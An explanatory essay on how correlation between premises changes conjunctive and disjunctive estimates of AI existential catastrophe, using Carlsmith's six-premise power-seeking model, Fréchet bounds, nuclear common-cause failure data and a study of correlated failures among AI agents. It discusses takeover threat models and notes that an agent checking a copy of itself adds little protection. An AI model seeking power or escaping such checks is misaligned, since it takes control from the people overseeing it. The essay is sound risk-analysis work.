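# How correlation between premises raises or lowers estimates of AI catastrophe

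## Chains of steps, alternative routes and the question of correlation

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. Extinction is the clearest example. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a broader definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, which includes any event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilization could realistically take. Humanity could therefore survive an existential catastrophe. For example, Carlsmith thinks it would very likely be one if AI systems permanently took power from nearly everyone, against human intentions. The probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is half-jokingly called P(doom).

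Published estimates of P(doom) can differ in which outcomes they count and what period they cover. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, includes extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It leaves out a world in which AI systems hold political control but let people run their private lives, which Carlsmith would probably include. Its horizon is a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's is 2070. These choices don't affect how probabilities combine, but they mean two authors' totals are seldom directly comparable.

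Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because there are none. Most people have little to base a single overall number on, so they split the question into parts. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne liken this to Fermi estimation, which means guessing an unknown quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in a city, by multiplying several rough guesses that are each easier to make. Carlsmith's reason has more to do with argument than accuracy, since two people who put a number on each premise can find out where they disagree. Carlsmith adds that a single overall guess can hide how many separate things have to happen.

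A single overall probability also has a practical drawback, because it doesn't show tradeoffs between dangers. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that a measure against one danger can increase another. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies may keep them from terrorists, but it may also help a few people concentrate power.

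The right way to combine the probabilities of the parts into an overall estimate depends on how the parts are related.

### What the terms mean

An event is anything that either happens or doesn't. A premise in an argument about AI asserts that some event will happen, so a premise has a probability too: a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The *marginal probability* of a premise A, written P(A), is its probability taken alone, without assuming anything about the other premises. The *conditional probability* P(B | A) is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. The two are connected by a rule that always holds:

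P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, when applying the rule to AI risk, that it does not require A and B to be independent. P(B | A) already accounts for any relation between them.

A and B are *independent* if learning that A is true doesn't change the probability of B, so that P(B | A) = P(B). Only then does multiplying the marginal probabilities, P(A) and P(B), give the probability that both are true. A and B are *positively correlated* if they are true together more often than independence would imply, and *negatively correlated* if they are true together less often.

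Suppose someone gives 40% to "developers fail to make a powerful AI system share human goals" and 40% to "nobody notices the problem in time". Multiplying the two gives a 16% chance of both. But if that person would raise the chance of nobody noticing to 60% on learning that the developers had failed, the probability of both is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. The two failures can be correlated without one causing the other, because they may have a *common cause*. Perhaps alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is harder than anyone hoped, for reasons that also make it hard to check.

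In a *conjunctive model*, catastrophe happens only if all the listed conditions hold. In a *disjunctive model*, it happens if at least one of them holds. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, points out that catastrophe can be no more likely than the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and is at least as likely as the most likely condition in a disjunctive one. The entry's conjunctive example is Carlsmith's report, with its six premises. Its disjunctive example is *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res 2022), a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about the many things that must all go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence.

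The entry describes both kinds of model as simplifications, which seems right. A *route* is one complete way of reaching catastrophe, however many steps it takes. For example, a disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is true. It then has two routes, one with two steps and one with a single step.

"Conjunctive" and "disjunctive" are easy to mix up because survival always has the opposite form from catastrophe. If catastrophe requires all of four conditions, survival requires only that one of them fail. Cappelen and colleagues base their estimate on four *safety layers*, any one of which would prevent catastrophe: a scientific barrier to very powerful AI, a ban on building it, success at alignment, and reliable oversight of the systems that are built. Catastrophe requires all four layers to fail, so their model of it is conjunctive.

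### Two trains

A local train and an express each run on 90% of days. One traveller has to change from the local to the express, and so needs both. Another can take either. How often does each traveller arrive?

Suppose two trains each run on 90% of days. How often a traveller arrives also depends on whether the trains tend to break down on the same days. If they break down independently, both run on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of days, so a traveller who needs both arrives 81% of the time. Both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of days, so a traveller who can take either arrives 99% of the time.

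Now suppose the trains never break down, and only a general strike stops them, on one day in ten. Each train still runs on 90% of days, but both run on the same days, so both travellers arrive 90% of the time. That is better than before for the traveller who needs both trains, and worse for the one who can take either.

Negative correlation works the other way. Say the railway is one driver short on every fifth day, and cancels the local and the express in turn. Each train again runs on 90% of days, but they never fail together. Counted over 100 days, the three cases look like this:

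| | Independent breakdowns | General strike only | One driver short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains run | 81 | 90 | 80 |
| Only the local runs | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Only the express runs | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither runs | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Traveller who needs both arrives | 81 | 90 | 80 |
| Traveller who can take either arrives | 99 | 90 | 100 |

The railway cancels 20 trains in every column, and the columns differ only in how often two cancellations fall on the same day. When more of them do, the connecting traveller loses fewer days, because one cancellation is already enough to ruin a day. The traveller with a choice loses more days, because that traveller is stranded only when both trains are cancelled.

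In this analogy, the trains are premises and arrival is catastrophe. Someone who assumes the premises are independent, when they are correlated more like the trains in a strike, will estimate 81% with a conjunctive model and 99% with a disjunctive one, although both should give about 90%. The same mistake makes one estimate too low and the other too high.

A gap of nine percentage points can matter much more when the conditions are individually unlikely, as people hope the failures of safety layers are. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time if they are independent, and 10% of the time if a single cause makes both fail. This is why Cappelen and colleagues say that humanity's prospects depend on how good each layer is and on whether the holes in one layer are independent of the holes in the others.

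### The dispute over multiplied estimates

The best-known complaint about multiplying probabilities is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Yudkowsky is a founder of the institute where Soares works and one of the earliest writers on catastrophic risk from AI. His essay opens with a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

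Yudkowsky mainly faults Silver for not fully imagining the world in which Trump reaches the later stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and so more likely to survive the remaining two. The stages are therefore positively correlated, and a forecaster who judges each stage using only what is known today leaves this out. One surprising nomination can't show that the method fails in general, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky also complains that people overlook alternative ways of reaching the outcome and avoid giving single stages high probabilities. Both errors can make an estimate too low, but they are separate from the problem of correlation.

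The same worry appears in the literature on AI. Carlsmith lists it among the possible biases of his report's method, since readers may find it hard to imagine really updating on the earlier premises and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, argues that the relations between the safety layers make doom more probable than one might first think. Readers could easily infer from such remarks that, as a general rule, ignoring correlation makes AI risk look smaller than it is.

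But this rule applies to chains, as with the traveller who needs both trains, and many authors think catastrophe is more like the case of the traveller who can take either. Barak lists five families of scenario that could make the arrival of advanced AI go very badly: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned systems, concentration of power among a few people, a geopolitical shift toward authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller harms add up. Barak says that these do not exclude one another. Not all of them are existential catastrophes in the strict sense. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) treats the arguments for doom as "destruction stories", some about misalignment and some about deliberate misuse, and suggests adding their probabilities after suitably conditioning each on the others.

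Suppose there are five routes to catastrophe, each with a marginal probability of 10%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is about 41%. If all five depend on a single fact, such as whether governments and companies handle AI incompetently, so that either all of them come true or none do, the chance is 10%. Assuming independence in that case would overstate the risk about fourfold. Soares, whose model is the standard example of the disjunctive kind, accepts a version of this point. He says survival is more likely than the product of the separate probabilities of the things that must go right, because those things are correlated. Routes can also be negatively correlated. If tight control over AI makes misuse less likely and a seizure of power more likely, as Barak suspects, then those two routes are somewhat negatively correlated, and assuming independence would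 understate the chance that at least one of them comes true.

Yudkowsky's complaints therefore combine less simply than they first appear to. Adding the routes a forecaster overlooked raises the estimate, but positive correlation among those routes limits the increase. Positive correlation among the steps of each route still raises the estimate.

Models with both structures are common enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) computes the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment as the sum of two paths:

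p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Both paths are chains that start with people building transformative AI (p₁) and AI taking over (p₂). Then either the AI is misaligned (p₃), or it is well aligned but not corrigible, meaning that people cannot correct it (p₄). The forum post *AI doom is not only disjunctive* also combines chains with alternative routes, but it treats each project to build artificial general intelligence as a separate route. It argues that several things must go wrong within any one project before that project destroys the world, but that there will be many projects and one disaster is enough. It also describes the projects' outcomes as highly correlated.

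The train example doesn't settle cases like these, because correlation now raises the estimate in one way and lowers it in another. Two questions remain. The first is what structure the published arguments about AI catastrophe have, judging by which probabilities are multiplied and which are added. The second is whether an estimate that treats all the premises as independent is too low or too high when catastrophe has several routes, each with several steps.

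## Why correlation helps "all" and hurts "at least one"

In the table of train journeys, the two travellers' arrivals add up to 180 in every column: 81 and 99, 90 and 90, 80 and 100. Any two events have a fixed total of this kind. The sum P(A) + P(B) counts every case in which both events happen twice, so to get the probability of at least one, subtract those cases once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

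The probabilities of "both" and "at least one" therefore always add up to P(A) + P(B). Correlation doesn't change P(A) or P(B), so if it raises the probability of "both", it lowers the probability of "at least one" by the same amount.

The amount that moves is the *covariance* of the two events, which is the probability of both minus what that probability would be under independence:

Cov(A, B) = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

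A covariance of 0.05 makes "both" five percentage points more likely than the independent calculation gives, and "at least one" five points less likely. To get the more familiar *correlation coefficient*, which lies between −1 and 1, divide the covariance by √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))). For two events of 50% each the divisor is 0.25, and the results are:

| Correlation coefficient | Both | At least one |
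|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The coefficient is harder to interpret when the events aren't equally likely. If A has a probability of 90% and B of 10%, their correlation is strongest when B happens only if A does. The probability of both is then 10%, instead of 9% if they were independent, and the coefficient is only 0.11. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a study of how AI agents fail together, found that measures of this kind can even rank two pairs of agents in the wrong order if their failure rates differ. A low coefficient is therefore weak evidence that correlation doesn't matter.

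Equal shifts in percentage points can also be very different ratios. In the earlier example of two safety layers that each fail 10% of the time, perfect correlation raises the chance that both fail from 1% to 10%, a tenfold increase. It lowers the chance that at least one fails from 19% to 10%, a drop of roughly half.

### How far correlation can move an estimate

Suppose someone has settled on the marginal probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of n events and knows nothing about how the events are related. The *Fréchet bounds* give the lowest and highest values that are still possible:

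max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

These limits are named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935, although George Boole's work on logic had implied them eighty years earlier. The upper limit on "all" and the lower limit on "at least one" are the two rules from the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide. To find the lower limit on "all", start with the probability that event i fails to happen, which is 1 − pᵢ. The chance that at least one event fails to happen is at most the sum of these probabilities, n − (p₁ + … + pₙ), so the chance that all the events happen is at least 1 minus that sum. Similarly, the chance that at least one event happens is at most p₁ + … + pₙ, which gives the upper limit on "at least one". Each limit can be reached under some pattern of correlation, so nobody can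 narrow the range without learning more about how the events are related.

| Events | All: lowest | All: if independent | All: highest | At least one: lowest | At least one: if independent | At least one: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Four at 75% | 0% | 31.6% | 75% | 75% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Six at 90% | 40% | 53.1% | 90% | 90% | almost 100% | 100% |
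| Five at 10% | 0% | 0.001% | 10% | 10% | 41% | 50% |

The ranges are often too wide to be much use. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that, for n premises, the lower limit on "all" is zero whenever the average probability is 1 − 1/n or less. With four premises that threshold is 75%, and many people would call an argument fairly strong if each of its four premises had a probability of 75%.

In the last row of the table, with five conditions of 10%, a conjunctive estimate that assumes independence could be too low by a factor of 10,000, while a disjunctive estimate could be too high by a factor of about four. A disjunctive estimate that assumes independence can never be too high by a factor of more than n, the number of events, but the error in a conjunctive estimate has no such limit. The limit holds because the disjunctive estimate can't exceed the sum of the probabilities, which is at most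 n times the largest of them, and the true value can't be lower than the largest.

The disjunctive error still matters because it can change the chance of survival by a much larger factor. With ten routes to catastrophe that each have a 50% chance, independence puts survival at 0.1%, while perfect correlation puts it at 50%.

When events are unlikely, negative correlation barely raises the chance that at least one of them happens. If two routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 19% if they are independent and 20% if they can never happen together. So even if tight control over AI reduces one danger while increasing another, as Barak suspects, a model that ignores the tradeoff underestimates the risk by at most one percentage point in this case.

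### A good world and a bad world

The Fréchet bounds allow for every pattern of correlation, including strange ones. A common cause produces a more ordinary pattern. Suppose the world is equally likely to be good or bad, perhaps bad because alignment is hard. Three events each have a probability of 0.8 in the bad world and 0.2 in the good one, and they are independent within each world.

Someone who doesn't know which world this is will give each event 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. If that person then treats the three events as independent, "all three" comes to 0.5³, or 12.5%, and "at least one" to 87.5%. The right way is to work out each world separately and then average:

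P(all three) = 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 26%

P(at least one) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8³) = 0.5 × 0.992 + 0.5 × 0.488 = 74%

The probability of all three events is about twice the independent figure, and the probability of at least one is 13.5 points lower. The correlation comes entirely from not knowing which world is the real one, since each event is evidence about that. No event in this model causes another. After the first event, the probability of the bad world rises from 50% to 80%, and that of the second event rises to 68%. After two events, the bad world is 94% likely and the third event is about 76.5% likely. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.765 gives the same 26%.

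The averaging step explains why the effect always goes in this direction. A function is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. *Jensen's inequality* states that the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The chance that three independent events of probability p all happen is p³, which is convex between 0 and 1. Its values at 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.26, but the mistaken calculation averages 0.2 and 0.8 first and then cubes the result, which gives only 0.125.

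The chance that none of the events happens is (1 − p)³, which is also convex, so a common cause makes "none" more likely as well as "all". "At least one" therefore becomes less likely. The same reasoning applies to any mixture of worlds and any number of events n from two up, because the average of pⁿ is greater than the nth power of the average p unless p is the same in every world. For two events, the difference is the variance of p across the worlds, which is 0.09 in this example.

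The common cause matters more when the worlds differ more. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, "all three" is 14%, barely above the 12.5% under independence. With 0.95 and 0.05, it is 43%. The relative gap also grows with the number of events. Ten events at 0.8 and 0.2 all happen 5.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% under independence, so even a moderate common cause can make a long chain more than fifty times as likely as you would get by multiplying the events' overall probabilities.

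The events needn't be equally likely, but the common cause must push them all in the same direction. Ahmed, Langberg and colleagues (1978) proved in *Two Concepts of Positive Dependence* that "all" is then at least as likely as the product of their separate probabilities, and gave an example of what can happen otherwise. A coin toss decides which of two quantities is zero, and the other takes a random value between 0 and 1. The toss is a common cause of both quantities, and they are independent once the result is known. But they are negatively correlated overall because they are never both above zero.

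### Where pairwise correlation is not enough

When two premises are positively correlated, the product of their probabilities is too low an estimate of the chance that both are true. With three premises, the product may not be too low even if every pair is positively correlated. An example by Ahmed and colleagues shows why. Suppose a number from 1 to 8 is drawn at random. Event A happens on 1, 2, 3 and 4, event B on 1, 2, 5 and 6, and event C on 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each event has a probability of 50%, and each pair shares two of the eight numbers, or 25%, exactly as independence requires. But no number belongs to all three events, so the probability of "all three" is zero.

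In this example exactly two events happen 75% of the time and none happens 25% of the time. Every pair becomes positively correlated if these figures change slightly, so that none of the events happens 26% of the time, exactly one 3%, exactly two 66% and all three 5%, with the 3% split evenly among the events and the 66% split evenly among the pairs. Each event still has a probability of 1% + 44% + 5% = 50%. Each pair happens together with probability 22% + 5% = 27%, which is more than the 25% that independence gives. But the probability of all three is only 5%, less than half of the 12.5% that independence gives.

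Bhardwaj and colleagues derive a formula that shows where the missing probability went. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) − P(A) × P(B) × P(C) = Cov(A, "B and C") + P(A) × Cov(B, C)

The last term is positive, as the pairwise check would suggest, but it is only 0.01, while the other term is −0.085. If A happens, the probability of B rises slightly to 54%, but if A and B both happen, the probability of C falls to 19%. Premises about AI could be related this way if any two developing disasters would alarm governments enough to prevent a third.

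"At least one" is 74% in this example, so independence overstates that as well. The exact tradeoff between "all" and "at least one" holds only for two events. With three, both can fall or both can rise. Ahmed and colleagues give an example of both rising, in which four outcomes are equally likely: A alone, B alone, C alone, or all three. The table compares the four cases, with each event at 50% probability throughout.

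| | Independent | Two worlds | Positive pairs, few triples | One event or all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 26% | 26% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 37.5% | 24% | 3% | 75% |
| Exactly two | 37.5% | 24% | 66% | 0% |
| All three | 12.5% | 26% | 5% | 25% |
| At least one | 87.5% | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Any given pair | 25% | 34% | 27% | 25% |

These examples work only if the pairs are weakly correlated. Suppose each of three events has a probability of 50% and each pair happens together with probability q. A's overlaps with B and with C both fall within A's 50%, so all three events must happen together with probability at least 2q − 0.5. Once q reaches 31.25%, a correlation coefficient of 0.25, "all three" can't fall below 12.5% and "at least one" can't rise above 87.5%. The coefficient is 0.36 in the two-worlds example and 0.08 in the counterexample.

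Even strong correlation between each pair of events doesn't determine the exact probability that all of them happen. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example of three events that each have a 60% chance, where each pair happens together 46.5% of the time. The probability of all three can then be anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5%. Assuming independence gives 21.6%, which is certainly too low in this case, but the exact size of the error is unknown.

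A condition that rules out the counterexamples has to involve all the premises at once. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra, 2025) defines two versions of *positive orthant dependence*. For events, the upper version requires "all happen" to be at least as likely as the product of their separate probabilities. The lower version requires "none happens" to be at least as likely as the product of their separate probabilities of not happening. The two versions are equivalent for two events but can differ for three or more, so an author then needs the upper version for a conjunctive model and the lower one for a disjunctive model. Neither is much help as a test, because each nearly restates the result the author wants to establish.

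*Association* is more useful, because it follows from facts about how the events come about. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, introduced the idea in a report for Boeing's research laboratories, and the general theory appeared in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). Give each event the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and write X for the whole list of values. The events are associated if

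Cov(f(X), g(X)) ≥ 0

for every pair of functions f and g that never decrease when one more event happens. For example, f could be 1 if A happens, and g could be 1 if B and C both do. This pair alone is enough to exclude the counterexample above, where its covariance is −0.085. It also leads directly to the result for "all":

P(A and B and C) ≥ P(A) × P(B and C) ≥ P(A) × P(B) × P(C)

The same argument extends to any number of events, and association can be shown without checking every possible f and g. Esary and colleagues show that independent variables are always associated, and that quantities which only increase with associated variables are associated too. So if each premise becomes more likely the harder alignment is, and otherwise depends only on separate, independent chance factors, the premises are associated. Assuming independence then makes the estimate for "all" too low and the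 estimate for "at least one" too high. The two-worlds model meets this condition, but an argument in which one premise becomes less likely as alignment gets harder may not.

### Rewording does not change the direction of the error

An estimate of catastrophe is also an estimate of survival, and authors are free to argue in terms of either. One might suspect that the error changes direction when "all" becomes "at least one". *De Morgan's laws*, which carry the name of the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan, describe how to translate between the two:

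not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

not (A or B) = (not A) and (not B)

The translation turns every event into its opposite, and opposites keep the correlation of the originals. The probability that neither A nor B happens is 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(A and B). Under independence it would be (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)), which equals 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(A) × P(B). Subtracting one from the other leaves P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B), and so

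Cov(not A, not B) = Cov(A, B)

Opposites of associated events are associated as well, as Esary and colleagues show, so this isn't limited to pairs.

In a model like Soares's, survival requires many things to go right. Suppose there are three, each with a probability of 0.8 in the good world and 0.2 in the bad one. The probability of survival is then 26%, but an author who assumes independence will put it at 12.5% and catastrophe at 87.5%. Another author might list the three corresponding failures instead and say that any one of them is fatal. Assuming independence, that author also gets 87.5% for catastrophe, when the answer should be 74%. Both authors overstate the risk, although the first multiplied three probabilities and the second listed alternatives. The direction of the error depends on whether *catastrophe* requires all the listed events or only one.

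Breaking "at least one" into cases doesn't help either. "A or B" is the same as "A, or else B without A", which makes the second case look like a chain of two steps:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

Assuming independence makes the second term too large when A and B are positively correlated. Negating only one of two events reverses the sign of their covariance, so "not A" and B are negatively correlated. If each event has a probability of 50% and their correlation coefficient is 0.5, P(B | not A) is 25%, and the probability of at least one event is 62.5%. Using 50% for P(B | not A) gives 75%, the same overestimate as before.

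All this holds only while the underlying events stay the same. An author who merges two premises and estimates the merged premise directly no longer has to assume how the two are related. That changes the model, so the error can change too.

### Series and parallel systems

Engineers have studied the same problem for decades, usually in machines whose failures they can count. A *series system*, like a chain, works only if every component works, so it fails if any one of them fails. A *parallel system*, like a hospital's backup generators, works if at least one component works, so it fails only if they all fail. Cappelen and colleagues' four safety layers form a parallel system, while the requirements for survival in Soares's model form a series system.

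Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for two positively correlated components, assuming independence makes a series system look less reliable than it is and a parallel system look more reliable than it is. A cautious engineer can accept the first error, but the second is more dangerous because people install backups to make total failure unlikely.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects its analysts to take this into account. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for estimating the risk of incidents at nuclear plants, describes several models of *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables more than one component. The simplest is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failure probability Q into a part that affects only that component and a shared part that disables the whole group:

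Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Suppose a plant has three generators, any one of which is enough, and each fails on 1% of demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail on one demand in a million. If β is instead 5%, one in twenty of each generator's failures comes from a shared cause that disables all the generators. Shared causes alone then make all three fail on 0.05 × 1% of demands, or one in 2,000. This small correlation makes total failure about 500 times as likely, and adding a fourth generator would barely help.

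The NRC can estimate such fractions from experience. Its handbook reports 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021. Plant models had applied the usual fractions to similar equipment in different reactors at the same site, but a preliminary review found that only about 10% of the recorded events involved more than one reactor, so the NRC now tells analysts to multiply the fractions for those cases by 0.1. Nobody has comparable records for the premises of an argument about AI catastrophe, so an author who adds correlation to such an argument can easily add too much.

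Engineers try to limit common causes by using backups of different kinds, with mixed results. The NRC handbook describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps, which had similar parts despite their different drives. A plant might also run several programs that separate teams have written for the same task. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of research on this approach, concludes that it can be expected to improve reliability, but that the assumption of independent failures is untenable. One reason is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so teams that never speak to each other can still make mistakes on the same hard cases. The difficulty of the input is then a common cause, like the bad world.

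Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the same problem in AI agents. They ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent hands its work to another, and varied whether the two used the same model. When they did, both agents failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. If the two fail equally often, then when one fails, the other also fails about 95% of the time. An agent that checks the work of a copy of itself therefore adds very little protection. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the correlation significantly, but choosing one from another company gave no significant further improvement.

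Correlation matters less when success requires a majority. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a system of three agents that each succeed 61% of the time, where at least two must succeed. The system fails 33.8% of the time if the agents are independent, and about 37% of the time with a correlation like the one they measured. Any two agents failing is enough to make the system fail, so there are three routes to failure with two steps each. Correlation makes each pair more likely to fail together, but it also makes the pairs' failures overlap more, which partly offsets the increase.

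## Arguments in which every step must hold

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have no failure records like the ones nuclear engineers use, so they have to supply each probability from their own judgment. It therefore matters whether they were judging marginal or conditional probabilities.

### A chain of six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, able to plan, and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands fairly accurately what it would gain from having power over people. In April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, Carlsmith gave these probabilities:

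| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
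| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult, but thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before deployment. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from everyone losing power.

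In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new figures for the premises, but none of them needed to change much. For example, 75, 90, 46, 75, 46 and 95% multiply to about 10%. The 2021 figures are therefore out of date, and useful mainly for showing how the method works.

Conditional probabilities are also easy to update, because each figure already assumes the earlier premises. A reader who now regards premise 1 as certain, and has learned nothing else relevant since 2021, can drop it and multiply the other five, which gives 7.9%. Dropping premise 2 as well gives 9.9%.

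Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070, because one could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. A system that doesn't meet the APS definition might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases, though he admits that this figure is especially unprincipled. Their probability can be added without adjusting for correlation, because at least one premise is false in each case, so none overlaps with the scenario in which all six are true. The total still leaves out misuse by people, and misalignment that does harm without power-seeking.

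The estimate is also unstable. Carlsmith reports that it moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are on his mind. When he entered low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. Moderate differences on each premise are enough to produce a range this wide. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, six at 61% to about 5%, and six at 86% to about 40%.

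He also tried drawing the values at random from a range for each premise. This narrowed the spread somewhat, but he warns that it misses certain correlations. For example, suppose the right figure for each of two premises is either 20% or 60%, with equal chances. If a simulation draws the two figures separately, their product averages 16% and reaches 36% only a quarter of the time. If the two figures are always high or low together, the product is 4% half the time and 36% half the time, and averages 20%. Separate draws can therefore make the range too narrow and the average too low.

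### If the six figures were marginal probabilities

Suppose somebody had given the same six figures as marginal probabilities, judging each premise without assuming any of the others. By the Fréchet bounds, the probability that all six are true could then be anything from 0 to 40%, because the smallest figure is 40% and the six add up to only 3.85, well short of the 5 at which the lower bound rises above zero. Independence would give 5.1%, but nothing in the figures themselves would favor that value over 1% or 30%. (It is a coincidence that the high end of Carlsmith's own range is also about 40%.)

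Carlsmith uses conditional probabilities, so a mistaken assumption of independence can't be the reason his estimate is 5% rather than 40%. He may still have misjudged some of the conditional probabilities.

An appendix to the report allows a small check. Carlsmith restates the argument there in three premises, partly to see whether having six of them had pushed the total down:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
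2. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy (35%).
3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The middle premise is the same as premise 3 of the longer version, but its probability is 35% instead of 40%, because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems. Carlsmith explains that without such incentives, fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to deploy. These figures show how he thinks the two premises are related. If the probability is 40% with strong incentives, which are 80% likely, and 35% overall, it must be 15% without them:

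0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%

The two premises are positively correlated in Carlsmith's estimates. Given premise 1, the chance that both are true is 0.8 × 40%, or 32%. Multiplying their separate probabilities, 80% and 35%, would give 28%. The first figure is roughly 15% higher, though the estimates are round numbers and this is only one pair of premises. Still, Carlsmith made at least one adjustment for correlation, and it was fairly small.

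The three-premise version gives 4.6%. Strictly, it should be at least as high as the longer version's 5.1%, because it drops the condition about incentives, but Carlsmith treats differences of this size as noise. The close match is only weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter, because he tried to keep his figures consistent. He also doubts that the exercise does much to reduce bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

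The appendix also turns the argument around and asks how humanity might avoid the catastrophe. Perhaps nobody can build APS systems by 2070 (35%). If they can, safe ones may not be much harder to build (65%). If they are, the misaligned ones may still not disempower everyone (80%). Each case assumes that the earlier ones failed, so the three can't overlap, and their probabilities add up:

35% + 0.65 × 65% + 0.65 × 0.35 × 80% = 95%

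This is the same conjunctive model of catastrophe, described from the side of survival.

### A five-stage estimate of 2.6%

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar estimate in 2025, also in terms of survival, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the same institute as Soares, wrote a long reply that restates the five stages in wording the blogger confirmed. Each is something that could prevent the catastrophe if the others don't:

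- Nobody ever builds AI systems that could seize power (10%).
- Ordinary training makes nearly all such systems safe (70%). The training in question is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the training shifts the model toward the outputs they prefer.
- Researchers find better methods that solve the problem, and developers use them (70%).
- People catch the systems doing something frightening, shut them down and ban them worldwide until alignment is solved (60%).
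- Advanced AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so the estimate is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

The blogger's estimate covers only misaligned AI, and the blogger gives a separate, higher figure for misuse. Harms considers the calculation a multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had already answered that charge by saying that each figure assumes the other stages have failed.

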